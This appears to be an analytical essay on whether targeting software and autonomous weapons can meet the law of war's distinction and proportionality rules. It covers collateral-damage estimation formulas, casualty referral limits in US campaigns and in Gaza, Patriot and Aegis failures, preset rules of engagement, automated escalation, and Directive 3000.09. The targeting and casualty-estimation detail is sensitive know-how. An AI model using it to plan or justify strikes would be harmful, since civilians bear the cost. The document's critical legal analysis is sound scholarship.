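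A similar argument for decision-support software rests on cross-checking. The worse classifier's list contains 27,000 fighters and 29,100 civilians. Suppose a second source of evidence confirms 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the civilians. If staff keep only the names that both sources support, the list shrinks to 24,300 fighters and 2,910 civilians. The share of fighters rises from 48 to 89 per cent, but 2,700 fighters drop off the list. AI could run such comparisons on far more targets than analysts could by hand.

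The calculation works only if the two sources make different mistakes, which rules out a second program that reads the same phone records.

Schieman replied to Arkin that soldiers who broke the law almost always understood what it required, and that machines did not. Arkin could answer that a civilian is better off facing a machine that spares him without understanding why than an angry soldier who knows the rules. Schieman's argument is stronger for unfamiliar situations, where a soldier can work out what a rule is for but a machine may repeat a pattern from its training.

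Assaad and Dorsey find the claims for AI reasonable if developers and armed forces engineer the systems carefully, but they think reports from Gaza show otherwise in practice. Those reports describe an army that had reduced its checks, so they don't rule out better results from a more careful force.

The volume of targets is a more serious problem for the optimists. Suppose analysts working by hand produce 100 targets and get 20 wrong, while the same staff using AI produce 1,000 and get 100 wrong. The error rate halves, but the force attacks five times as many wrong targets. Because the law assesses each attack separately, the force could truthfully report better compliance while killing more people by mistake.

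### Does the law require a human to judge?

Jensen argues that Article 57 does not require a human to carry out the analysis it prescribes, and that a machine may one day do it as well or better. He wants weapons to achieve the "best application possible" of the law, which may be better than people can manage. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

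The ICRC takes the opposite view. It holds that the rules require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make context-specific judgements, and that any AI system must leave them able to do so. Jensen lists Greece and Germany among the states that see some human control as a legal requirement, but he finds no consensus on how much.

The wording of Article 57 gives some support to each side. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which most naturally means people, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Jensen borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot bombs a target through cloud. The pilot has had a briefing on the target and the intelligence but can't see the target and hasn't verified the intelligence himself, so he relies on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who validated the target. Few lawyers would call that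 strike unlawful merely because the pilot made no judgement of his own about the target.

But in that example, the pilot could reasonably trust the earlier validation because people on the staff had examined that particular target. If software nominates the target and an officer approves it in 20 seconds, the pilot is relying on a check that hardly took place. When an autonomous weapon finds its own target an hour after launch, no one has examined that target, so its users have to verify in advance, by testing the weapon and limiting where it may operate and what it may attack.

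Jensen accepts much of this. He relies on the same words in Article 57 to hold commanders responsible for sending such weapons into battle, and he says that states may not field a weapon that can't apply the rules. He doesn't say when the technology will be good enough. Existing law therefore doesn't clearly settle whether a human must approve every strike, but it already forbids commanders to launch a weapon without good reason to expect it to tell fighters from civilians where they are sending it.

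## Can proportionality be judged with a machine or in advance?

An attack with a weapon that reliably distinguishes fighters from civilians can still break the proportionality rule by killing too many bystanders. Before an attack on the warehouse full of rockets, the staff estimates how many civilians the bomb would hurt and how much losing the rockets would weaken the enemy. The commander then decides whether the harm would be excessive compared with that advantage. Software already helps estimate the harm, but it is much less suited to making the final decision.

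### How a staff estimates civilian harm

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced with a classified version, divides collateral damage estimation into five levels. At each of the first four, an analyst draws a danger zone around the target and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis usually stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which generally shrinks the zone by restricting the weapon.

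At level one, the analyst confirms that the staff has identified the target and that the rules of engagement permit attacking it. The zone at this level is wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American arsenal. Level two assumes a precision-guided weapon, and level three assumes a particular warhead and fuze. At level four, the analyst considers how nearby buildings are built. A bomb at this level needs a delayed fuze so that it explodes underground or inside the target, where soil or walls absorb the fragments.

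If civilian objects remain inside the zone, the analyst estimates casualties at level five:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors or in buildings close to the explosion, and 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer half of the zone touches.

Suppose a four-storey block of flats, 60 feet by 50, stands near the warehouse. Half of its 12,000 square feet of floor space lies in the outer part of the zone. The population figures below are invented.

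| | Night, standard figures | Day, standard figures | Day, with displaced families inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per 1,000 square feet | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| People in the affected 6,000 square feet | 24 | 9 | 36 |
| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimated casualties, rounded up | 6 | 3 | 9 |

If the commander may approve up to five casualties, staff using the standard figures would mark the target "day attack only". But if families who fled the fighting have moved into the flats, a daytime strike would probably cause nine casualties instead of three.

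The Joint Chiefs tell staff never to present the result as a precise casualty count. The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, and secondary explosions. Leaving out secondary explosions matters for the warehouse, because exploding rockets could damage the flats more than the bomb would.

According to a 2021 article in Defense Daily, an American trade publication, a single American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul in March 2017 set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there. The general who investigated concluded that the officer would have refused if he had known.

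A single expected figure can hide a small risk of many deaths. One strike might be almost certain to kill five people, while another has a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 5 per cent chance of killing 100. Both have an expected toll of five. The Joint Chiefs require staff to tell the commander about assumptions and uncertainties, but the staff still compares the single figure with the limit.

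### What AI can improve

Population data is the most obvious candidate. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his colleagues used old census figures. He later worked with a university on tools that would use combined phone data to show when people were in an area. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) reports that the Israeli military used a related method in Gaza, moving from detailed surveillance to statistical models based on phone use.

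Phone data could show that the flats near the warehouse had filled up. It would miss small children and anyone whose phone had no power, so the model would have to correct for both. Phone data is probably better than an old census but worse than watching the building, and in Gaza it reportedly replaced closer surveillance.

Software could also refine the blast estimate. The 2015 method has only two casualty factors, and its tables generally assume rolling terrain and soft soil. A simulation that used the real shape and materials of the flats could distinguish rooms facing the warehouse from rooms behind a thick wall. It could also compare many combinations of fuze, angle and aiming point to help the staff find the least harmful way to destroy the rockets.

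To improve such a model, engineers need to know how many people past strikes killed. Garlasco said American forces never checked their estimates against real deaths because they had stopped investigating on the ground. A Pentagon spokesman replied that many factors cause civilian deaths, so it was generally impractical to measure how well one tool worked. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, pointing to differences between predicted and actual harm. His argument is even stronger for AI, because a model that nobody checks can repeat the same error in every estimate.

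A footnote in the Joint Chiefs' instruction says that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Even a perfect blast model would not prevent these, because the staff may bomb the wrong house even if they count the neighbours correctly.

### Why "excessive" is not a calculation

Military advantage is harder to estimate than civilian harm. Software might estimate how many rockets a warehouse holds and how soon the enemy could replace them, but the rockets' importance also depends on the commander's plan and on what the enemy intends to do next. Investigators can count the dead after a strike, but forecasts of military advantage are hard to test because nobody can observe how the war would have gone without the strike.

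The advantage also depends on hitting the right target. In the earlier example, 81 per cent of strikes were aimed at the intended fighter, so almost one in five would endanger people nearby for no military gain. A staff that credits each strike with the full value of killing the fighter overstates the advantage.

The law sets no fixed rate for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A government could set one, such as two civilian deaths per rocket launcher, and software could apply it. But whoever chose the rate would have made the judgement before knowing anything about the particular strike. A program trained on past approvals would have a similar problem, because it would learn how much harm earlier commanders had tolerated.

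Courts apply a test much like the reasonable-commander standard. In December 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. According to the tribunal's case summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), an attack is disproportionate if "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges found one shelling attack disproportionate as planned, even though half the victims were soldiers.

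A commander can use a machine's estimate under this test, but has to know enough about it to use it reasonably. A commander who sees "3 casualties" and doesn't know that the figure comes from a pre-war census is poorly informed. If displaced people have been moving into the area for weeks, a reasonable commander would ask whether the estimate includes them. To convict someone of a disproportionate attack, the prosecution must also prove that the accused launched it wilfully, knowing the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely.

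Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that AI weakens the proportionality judgement even when a person formally makes it. A commander can anchor on an early casualty estimate and adjust too little when new information arrives. Commanders who keep following recommendations may also lose the skill to judge for themselves. Dorsey accepts that the same tools can help protect civilians. She also places AI within a longer trend of turning legal judgements into numbers.

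The risk of anchoring is plausible, since the commander receives the estimate before deciding. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, because the study Dorsey cites concerns AI-assisted design, not military command. Her broader objection to numbers needs some qualification, because language models can now write a detailed argument about whether harm is excessive. A commander could ask one for the best case against a strike. That would help if it raised a fact the staff had missed, but the commander would still have to decide whether the argument was right.

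### When a limit for referral becomes a permission

American forces adopted numerical limits on expected civilian deaths after a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. Peter Gersten, who then headed the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that a lawyer at Central Command stopped the strike because nobody could prove that four people near Omar were bodyguards. Some months later, the command held a conference to set limits in advance. Gersten said the limits were meant mainly for use against lawyers and "other second guessers". If the limit was six and four bystanders were present, the commander could go ahead with the strike.

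Officially, the casualty cutoff in the 2015 instruction only determined who had to approve a strike. A strike expected to exceed it needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power. An officer whose strike fell below the cutoff still had to decide whether the harm would be excessive. With a cutoff of five, killing four civilians to destroy one empty truck could still be unlawful, while killing eight to stop a missile launch against a city could be lawful.

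This procedure makes the legal question easy to overlook. The last of the instruction's five basic questions is whether the harm is excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher command. The appendix on casualty estimates repeats only the part about referral, although it states the proportionality rule separately. An officer with dozens of targets to approve could come to assume that an estimate below the cutoff answers both questions. Doctrine from CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, describes damage estimation as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework. A commander can therefore reject a strike with a low estimate as well as approve one with a high estimate.

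The American limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, with higher numbers for some leaders. Gersten later served as a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State and sometimes asked for permission to exceed the limit. He said General Lloyd Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Gersten saw this as trust in his judgement, and he may have asked only in strong cases. Even so, his account suggests that having to ask seldom stopped a strike he wanted.

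The Pentagon dropped the cutoffs in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, argued that lower limits had led to better outcomes for civilians. The retired general David Deptula objected that a limit of zero was far stricter than the law requires and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His objection is a reason to allow exceptions for important targets, but a low limit with exceptions still requires someone senior to review the strikes expected to harm more civilians.

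Immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers order strikes in Gaza that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by Reuters in *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). Israel Hayom's account of the same investigation puts the earlier limit at zero to five and adds that senior commanders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians.

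Dorsey quotes a source in Abraham's article on Lavender who said that a strike killing 20 civilians was allowed "even without special permission" if the target had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two. In practice, the source said, "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct 7* reports that the Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said its methods had consistently followed the law. The military also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. In its earlier reply about Lavender, it said that staff assess each strike individually. A limit of 20 could be consistent with the law if officers did weigh each case, but the source's account suggests they did not. Hamas's conduct does not remove the duty to weigh civilian deaths, because under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I one side's violations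 do not release the other from its obligations to civilians.

Killing one junior fighter at home usually brings a small military advantage, so 20 expected civilian deaths would be very hard to justify in most such strikes. Killing a senior commander who is directing an attack brings a larger advantage, but allowing 100 civilian deaths for anyone of that rank would also ignore what each commander was doing.

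Raising a limit also reduces the number of proposed strikes that senior commanders see. Suppose that out of 100 proposed strikes, 40 have an expected toll of five or fewer, 50 have a toll between six and 20, and ten have a higher toll. With a limit of five, 60 proposals go to a senior commander, compared with only ten if the limit is 20. If AI then produces ten times as many proposals with the same mix, junior officers will decide 900 of the 1,000 under the higher limit.

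### Does the law count the total?

Suppose a force carries out 500 strikes on junior fighters and expects each to kill five civilians. With a referral limit of 20 expected civilian deaths, none of these strikes would go to a senior commander. An officer might approve every strike as proportionate without anyone deciding whether the expected total of 2,500 civilian deaths was acceptable.

The proportionality rule does not clearly apply to the total across many attacks, because Article 51 refers to "an attack" and the attacker weighs each one separately. In the Kupreškić case in 2000, ICTY judges suggested that repeated attacks in a legal grey area might become unlawful through their cumulative effect. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia replied the same year that an accumulation of lawful attacks is not in itself a crime. The committee's view fits the wording of the treaty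 better, so the figure of 2,500 would not by itself prove a violation.

The results of earlier strikes should affect what a commander expects from the next one. If the first 50 strikes were expected to kill an average of five civilians each but killed an average of ten, a well-informed commander should expect about ten deaths from the 51st, unless something has changed. A staff that keeps estimating five is no longer making reasonable use of its information.

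The total number of civilian deaths also matters when commanders justify a small strike by a large goal. Several states declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. If a commander counts the benefit of destroying an entire battalion, then to be consistent the commander must also count the civilians killed in all the strikes meant to destroy it. Otherwise the advantage of the whole campaign is weighed against only the five deaths from a single strike.

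Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, a term that covers more than attacks. A senior commander who sees the total of expected civilian deaths rising therefore has a legal reason to reconsider the weapons, the hours of attack or the kinds of target. Before AI, a shortage of targets limited that total. A staff that could prepare only 50 of these strikes would have expected 250 deaths. Software that finds 500 targets removes that limit, but it can also keep a running total for the commander.

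### How long does a judgement made at launch hold?

All commanders judge proportionality slightly in advance, since even a fast missile takes time to arrive. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts can account for this delay when a target is moving by drawing danger zones around buildings along the vehicle's likely route. They can treat a strike as low-risk only if they are reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside those zones when the weapon explodes. Engineers could give an autonomous weapon the same zones, which would protect known buildings but not a family that had stopped by the road.

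Supporters of advance judgement argue that a commander can weigh the possible harm before launch if the weapon operates within narrow limits. In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea proposed draft articles along these lines. Under their draft, users would have to consider how well the weapon performs and whether civilians will be in the area while it operates.

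In her work on decision-support software, Dorsey argues that the law requires a case-by-case assessment and that no one can settle proportionality in advance with absolute numbers. The dispute is partly about what counts as a case. The launch and the strike are close enough to judge together if a weapon searches one small area for ten minutes. But if it searches a district all day and attacks six launchers, the commander has approved six strikes without knowing where any of them would happen.

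A forecast quickly becomes less reliable as it covers more time and a larger area. Suppose a commander launches at night because an area is empty, and each hour there is a 1 per cent chance that civilians will enter any given square kilometre. If arrivals in different places and hours are independent, the chance that the area stays empty falls from 99 per cent for one square kilometre over one hour to about 37 per cent for 20 square kilometres over five hours. Orders can limit both time and area, but the commander must know how quickly the forecast goes out of date to set those limits. The Joint Chiefs call damage estimates "perishable" even for ordinary strikes.

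The military advantage can change too. A launcher may run out of rockets, or the troops it threatened may withdraw. Even a weapon that recognises the launcher correctly could not detect that destroying it had become less important.

The duty to cancel an attack continues after launch, and an operator with a working video link can meet it. If jamming cuts the link, the operator may never learn that civilians have arrived. Accepting the argument that the duty then never arises, because nothing has "become apparent" to anyone, would reward a force for choosing weapons that leave it unable to see the target. The duty to choose methods that minimise civilian harm applies before launch, so a commander who expects jamming should use another weapon where feasible, or shorten the mission enough for the forecast made before launch to hold.

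Engineers can also build a cancellation rule into the weapon. A rule such as "break off if anyone is within 100 metres" replaces the legal weighing with a stricter limit, so the software only has to detect people. This rule could work at sea or in open desert, but in a town the sensor might miss people indoors. A rule that allows five deaths per launcher is much harder to defend, because the commander would have to know before launch that destroying any launcher the weapon might find would justify five deaths.

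## Can rules of engagement and delegated authority govern machine-speed force?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders about force written before the case is known, and so is a weapon setting such as "break off if anyone is within 100 metres". A soldier at a checkpoint applies rules that a headquarters drafted weeks earlier, but he can call a superior if the car in front of him doesn't fit them. A weapon firing at machine speed applies its criteria as written, so much more depends on what its commanders put in them.

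### From the single shot to the settings

Rules of engagement divide the decision to fire among several ranks, and can set how sure each must be of the target's identity. A patrol might be free to fire rifles at anyone shooting at it, but need a colonel's approval for artillery and a general's for an air strike inside a town. Vestner's article for the Lieber Institute describes two kinds of order that work alongside rules of engagement. Targeting directives restrict which objects a force may attack and give staff instructions for limiting collateral damage. Tactical directives regulate one type of mission or one weapon, so an autonomous weapon could have its own directive.

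Air defence crews also work under a standing order on when they may fire. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they haven't identified as friendly, including unidentified ones.

If a crew applies that change, someone still looks at each aircraft before firing, but if software applies it, the officer who changed the order has in effect decided every shot that follows. Both the decision to fire and any mistakes in it are then made when the software is set, rather than shot by shot.

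The rank needed to change a weapon's setting should depend on all the shots the change could lead to. Suppose falling debris kills one person on the ground for every 100 interceptions over a town. A captain who approves one interception accepts a 1 per cent chance of a death, but one who switches on automatic fire for a night of 200 interceptions should expect two deaths. If a single strike with two expected deaths would need a colonel's approval, switching on automatic fire should need it too.

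### Aegis, Patriot and their mistakes

Air defence crews have used preset criteria for decades. The Aegis combat system on many American warships links a radar to computers and missiles. Before a mission, the crew enters "doctrine statements", which describe a threat by features such as its speed, height, direction and transponder reply. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four levels of automation in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The first is manual control. In the next two, the system prepares the shot and a person fires it. In the fourth, "Auto-Special", the system fires at anything that meets the criteria unless someone stops it. A captain can reserve Auto-Special for low, fast missiles and keep everything else under manual control.

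Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, classifies objects by how they fly. A steep, very fast track suggests a ballistic missile, while an object diving towards the battery's own radar may be an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. In auto-fire mode, the classification can lead directly to a launch.

The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 on its captain's order, not in an automatic mode. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers had two missiles fired at it. Crew members had told him that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but a Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the ship's recorded data showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian transponder code. The inquiry blamed stress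 and an unconscious distortion of the data by people who expected an attack.

The ROE also contributed. An Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before, and the United States had then made it clearer to captains in the Gulf that they could fire first if an aircraft showed hostile intent. The rule was reasonable after the Stark, but it made the airliner's safety depend on how a frightened crew read its screens. The ship sent warnings, but most were on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive.

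The Patriot missile system's mistakes in 2003 began with automated classification. In March, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered threats worldwide rather than just those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was working without its full communications equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

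On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, meaning to decide later whether to fire. But the system was still in auto-fire mode, which left that decision to the machine, so it launched.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

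Air defence is nevertheless one of the easier settings for automatic fire, because the target is usually an unmanned object on a threatening course. Airliners follow published routes and carry transponders, and most of the sky around a warship is empty. In a city, a speed threshold cannot distinguish a man carrying a rocket from one carrying a pipe. The commander would also have to weigh harm to people nearby, which is rarely necessary over open sea. The use of automatic fire against incoming machines therefore gives little support to using it against people.

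### Writing the orders in advance

Vestner proposes rules of engagement (ROE) as the main tool for regulating military AI, partly because they can add ethical limits to the political and legal ones. ROE could confine a system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks. They could also set time checks and specify whether a person must control the system directly, share control with it or supervise it. The system would flag anything unexpected, and the ROE would specify when the operator should inform a superior. ROE could also require a new legal review if an algorithm develops a new feature.

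An armed force could adopt most of this quickly, because it already has people who write ROE and a chain of command that enforces them. The weak point is the flag for unexpected events. A system can flag what its engineers designed it to treat as unusual, such as a lost signal or two sensors that disagree. In 2003 Patriot fitted the Tornado into an existing category instead of treating it as unusual.

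Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks whether commanders could do their moral reasoning before an operation, since careful moral reasoning can't be sped up much. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide how they should be treated if they later become unable to choose. After working with an autonomous system in training, trials and simulation, a commander would similarly approve an "advance control directive" for it.

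She identifies three situations in which people struggle to stay responsible: many systems acting at once, systems acting too fast to follow, and systems acting so slowly that attention drifts. Simulation could help with each. Engineers could use it to break a swarm's behaviour into parts, slow down a fast cyber defence until officers could examine every decision, or compress a submarine drone's weeks of travel into a few eventful minutes. A commander who had seen a system fail in 50 simulated attacks would know much more about it than one who had only read the manual.

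The medical comparison is limited because a patient's directive mainly affects the patient, while a commander's directive affects people who never agreed to it. A doctor reading the patient's directive at the bedside can also see when the situation differs from the one the patient imagined, but an autonomous weapon may have no one in that position. Unlike an incapacitated patient, a commander can still make decisions throughout the operation and can withdraw the directive between attacks. Devitt presents her proposal as a method and leaves the specific legal and operational limits to be set for each deployment.

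### A sample rule and two surprises

Suppose a base commander wants an automatic gun and jammer to defend an ammunition depot near a town against small attack drones. The order might look like this.

| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Area | Within 3 km of the depot and below 500 metres; the gun may never fire towards the town |
| Duration | 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., ending then unless the base commander renews it |
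| Target class | Small unmanned aircraft flying towards the depot at more than 60 km/h and sending no friendly signal |
| Weapons | Jamming first; the gun only once the drone is within 1 km |
| Hold fire | A crewed aircraft is in the area, radar and camera disagree, the operator's link fails, or the gun has already engaged ten drones in ten minutes |
| Who is told | The operator, of every shot and every hold; the base commander and legal adviser, of any object the system can't classify |
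| Changes | Only the base commander may widen the rule; any operator may stop the system |

At 11 p.m. an aid group's drone takes off with blood for a hospital on the far side of the depot. The usual route is closed, so it flies straight over the depot at 80 km/h. It sends no friendly signal because nobody gave the aid group one. The drone is following a stored route, so the jammer doesn't stop it. The gun then destroys it, in compliance with every line of the order.

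The commander could add a list of medical flights, but the list would miss the next unusual aircraft. It would be better to ask whether automatic fire was necessary. At 80 km/h, the drone takes 90 seconds to fly from the edge of the area to the 1 km line. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a drone on camera, three operators can check 12 drones in that time. The order could therefore require a person to approve each shot unless more than 12 drones arrive together. The blood delivery would probably get through on a quiet night, though perhaps not during a mass attack.

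The enemy can also send ten cheap decoys, wait for the gun to reach its limit of ten engagements, and then send the real attack. The commander included that limit to stop a malfunctioning gun, but here it leaves the depot open to attack. The order should have stated what happens after a hold. If the gun returns to manual control when it reaches the limit, the operators can still defend the depot.

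The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, lists human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, an American research organisation. A commander can check an order against this list before signing it. The list will not cover every failure, so the order also needs a short duration and an operator who can stop the weapon.

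### When two sides' rules meet

A commander can test an order against imagined surprises, but not against the secret settings of an enemy's automated systems. Suppose two rival states patrol the same strait in peacetime. State A's ships automatically jam any drone within 5 km and shoot down any drone within 2 km. State B's drones fly straight home if they lose their radio link. B's coastal batteries automatically fire at any ship that destroys a B aircraft, and A's ships fire back at any battery that attacks them.

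A drone from B drifts within 5 km of a ship from A, which jams it. The drone turns for home on a straight line that happens to pass over the ship. At 100 km/h, it covers the 3 km between the two limits in 108 seconds. The ship shoots it down, the battery fires at the ship, and the ship fires back. Sailors and gunners may be dead within a few minutes, although no one in either government decided to fight and each setting looked defensive to the officer who approved it.

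In a war game reported in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The game shows how this can happen, but a game with so few players can't be used to estimate how often it would happen in reality.

The most useful safeguard is to limit automatic fire to the incoming object and require a person to approve any shot at the ship, aircraft or battery that launched it. In the strait, the exchange would then pause after B lost one drone. The drawback is that a real attacker may fire a second salvo while someone decides. Rivals could also tell each other what their drones do when they lose contact. They are less likely to share their firing criteria, because an enemy could use them to evade the defences. Even hostile navies can sometimes reach agreements of this kind. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union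 agreed on some rules of behaviour at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships.

An outsider might also start the exchange on purpose. US Senator Ruben Gallego raised a related danger in a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary, warning that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country because of a friendly-fire incident (Gallego, 2026). That gives an adversary a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident.

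### Loosened rules and unlawful orders

Good ROE settings protect people only while commanders keep them. Because ROE are usually stricter than the law, a government can loosen them considerably without breaking it. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". The Israeli military raised its casualty limits in October 2023, which shows how quickly an armed force can change such rules after an attack.

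When a headquarters loosens the rules for soldiers, officers have to brief them, and some units will ask questions or stay cautious. A software change can reach every weapon within minutes and take effect without that questioning or caution. The same speed can help civilians when a commander tightens the rules. Much therefore depends on whether loosening a setting requires more approvals than tightening it.

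Soldiers also have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality any ordinary person would recognise, such as an order to shoot prisoners. States differ on when soldiers may disobey. Grimal and Pollard write in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that American soldiers may do so only when the act is clearly unlawful. Germany also requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and to serve the purposes of the armed forces.

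Soldiers rarely refuse orders, and most did not refuse at My Lai in 1968, when American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. But the pilot Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between soldiers and villagers and saved some of the villagers. A weapon running on preset criteria can't decide to intervene like that. If someone enters a hospital's coordinates, it attacks the hospital unless an engineer has built in a check to prevent it. A government using such weapons also needs fewer people's cooperation to commit a massacre.

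Grimal and Pollard want future machines to refuse some orders. Under their "robot rules of engagement", separate systems would each check one thing about an order, such as whether the target was still valid or whether the expected harm was proportionate. The machine would also look for signs of revenge or self-preservation in the person giving the order. It would reject an order that resulted from human error, even if the order was lawful. They compare this to an anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's mistake, and argue that the duty to take precautions may require commanders to use such machines.

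Their comparison also shows the danger of an automatic veto. As they note, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. A defensive weapon that wrongly refused an order could let a missile through. An automatic veto is also poorly suited to judging proportionality, for the same reasons that software can't decide that a strike is proportionate.

A narrower and more promising check would have software refuse to fire at any building on the no-strike list until two named officers had approved removing it from the list. Developers can also train AI systems to decline some orders, as language models already decline some requests. But whoever controls the software can retrain it or remove the check, so a government that wants to give unlawful orders can first switch off the refusal. It can't remove a soldier's conscience this way, although it can dismiss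 the soldier. Machine refusal therefore protects better against mistakes and rogue officers than against a government's own policy.

### American policy since 2012

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. It doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review many systems before the armed forces develop or field them. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) argues that the January 2023 revision clarified the policy more than it changed it. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the change was not radical but called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

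The directive's exemptions follow the air defence precedent. Since 2012, operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks have been exempt from the senior review, provided they don't target people. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version extended the exemption to systems that protect unmanned vehicles. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn told the publication that this made an armed robot dog easier to develop. The original reason for the exemption, that a crew under missile attack may die if the system waits for approval, is weaker for unmanned vehicles because they have no crew to save.

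A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. For an autonomous weapon, that makes sense only if "in the loop" includes the person who switched the weapon on.

The April 2026 targeting doctrine looks ahead to AI that may one day initiate actions, but it also contains warnings. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. It cautions against relying too heavily on AI output, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the ROE whatever tool they use, so an officer would answer for an action that AI started. The doctrine doesn't tell officers which settings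 they are allowed to choose.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive and sets terms for AI suppliers. No public text of the new directive appears to have come out by early December. Congress may know more, since a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

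The memorandum calls for AI that is lawful and also "steerable, and controllable". Those aims are usually compatible, but they would conflict if an order were unlawful, and the memorandum doesn't explain which should take priority. It does tell the Pentagon to adopt systems that respect the chain of command.

Gallego fears that a hurried rewrite will remove safeguards. He credits the 2023 version with keeping weapons within geographical limits, letting operators terminate an attack, and making systems hard for an enemy to manipulate, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The depot order contains the same kinds of limit. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His argument is convincing about friendly fire,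 since no commander wants a weapon that attacks his own troops. It is less convincing about civilians, since the missiles at Minab worked reliably and hit the building that planners had chosen.

An annual review could help if it lets officials respond to incidents and new tests, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen the policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The paper also argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would put targeting software under rules closer to those for the weapons it directs.

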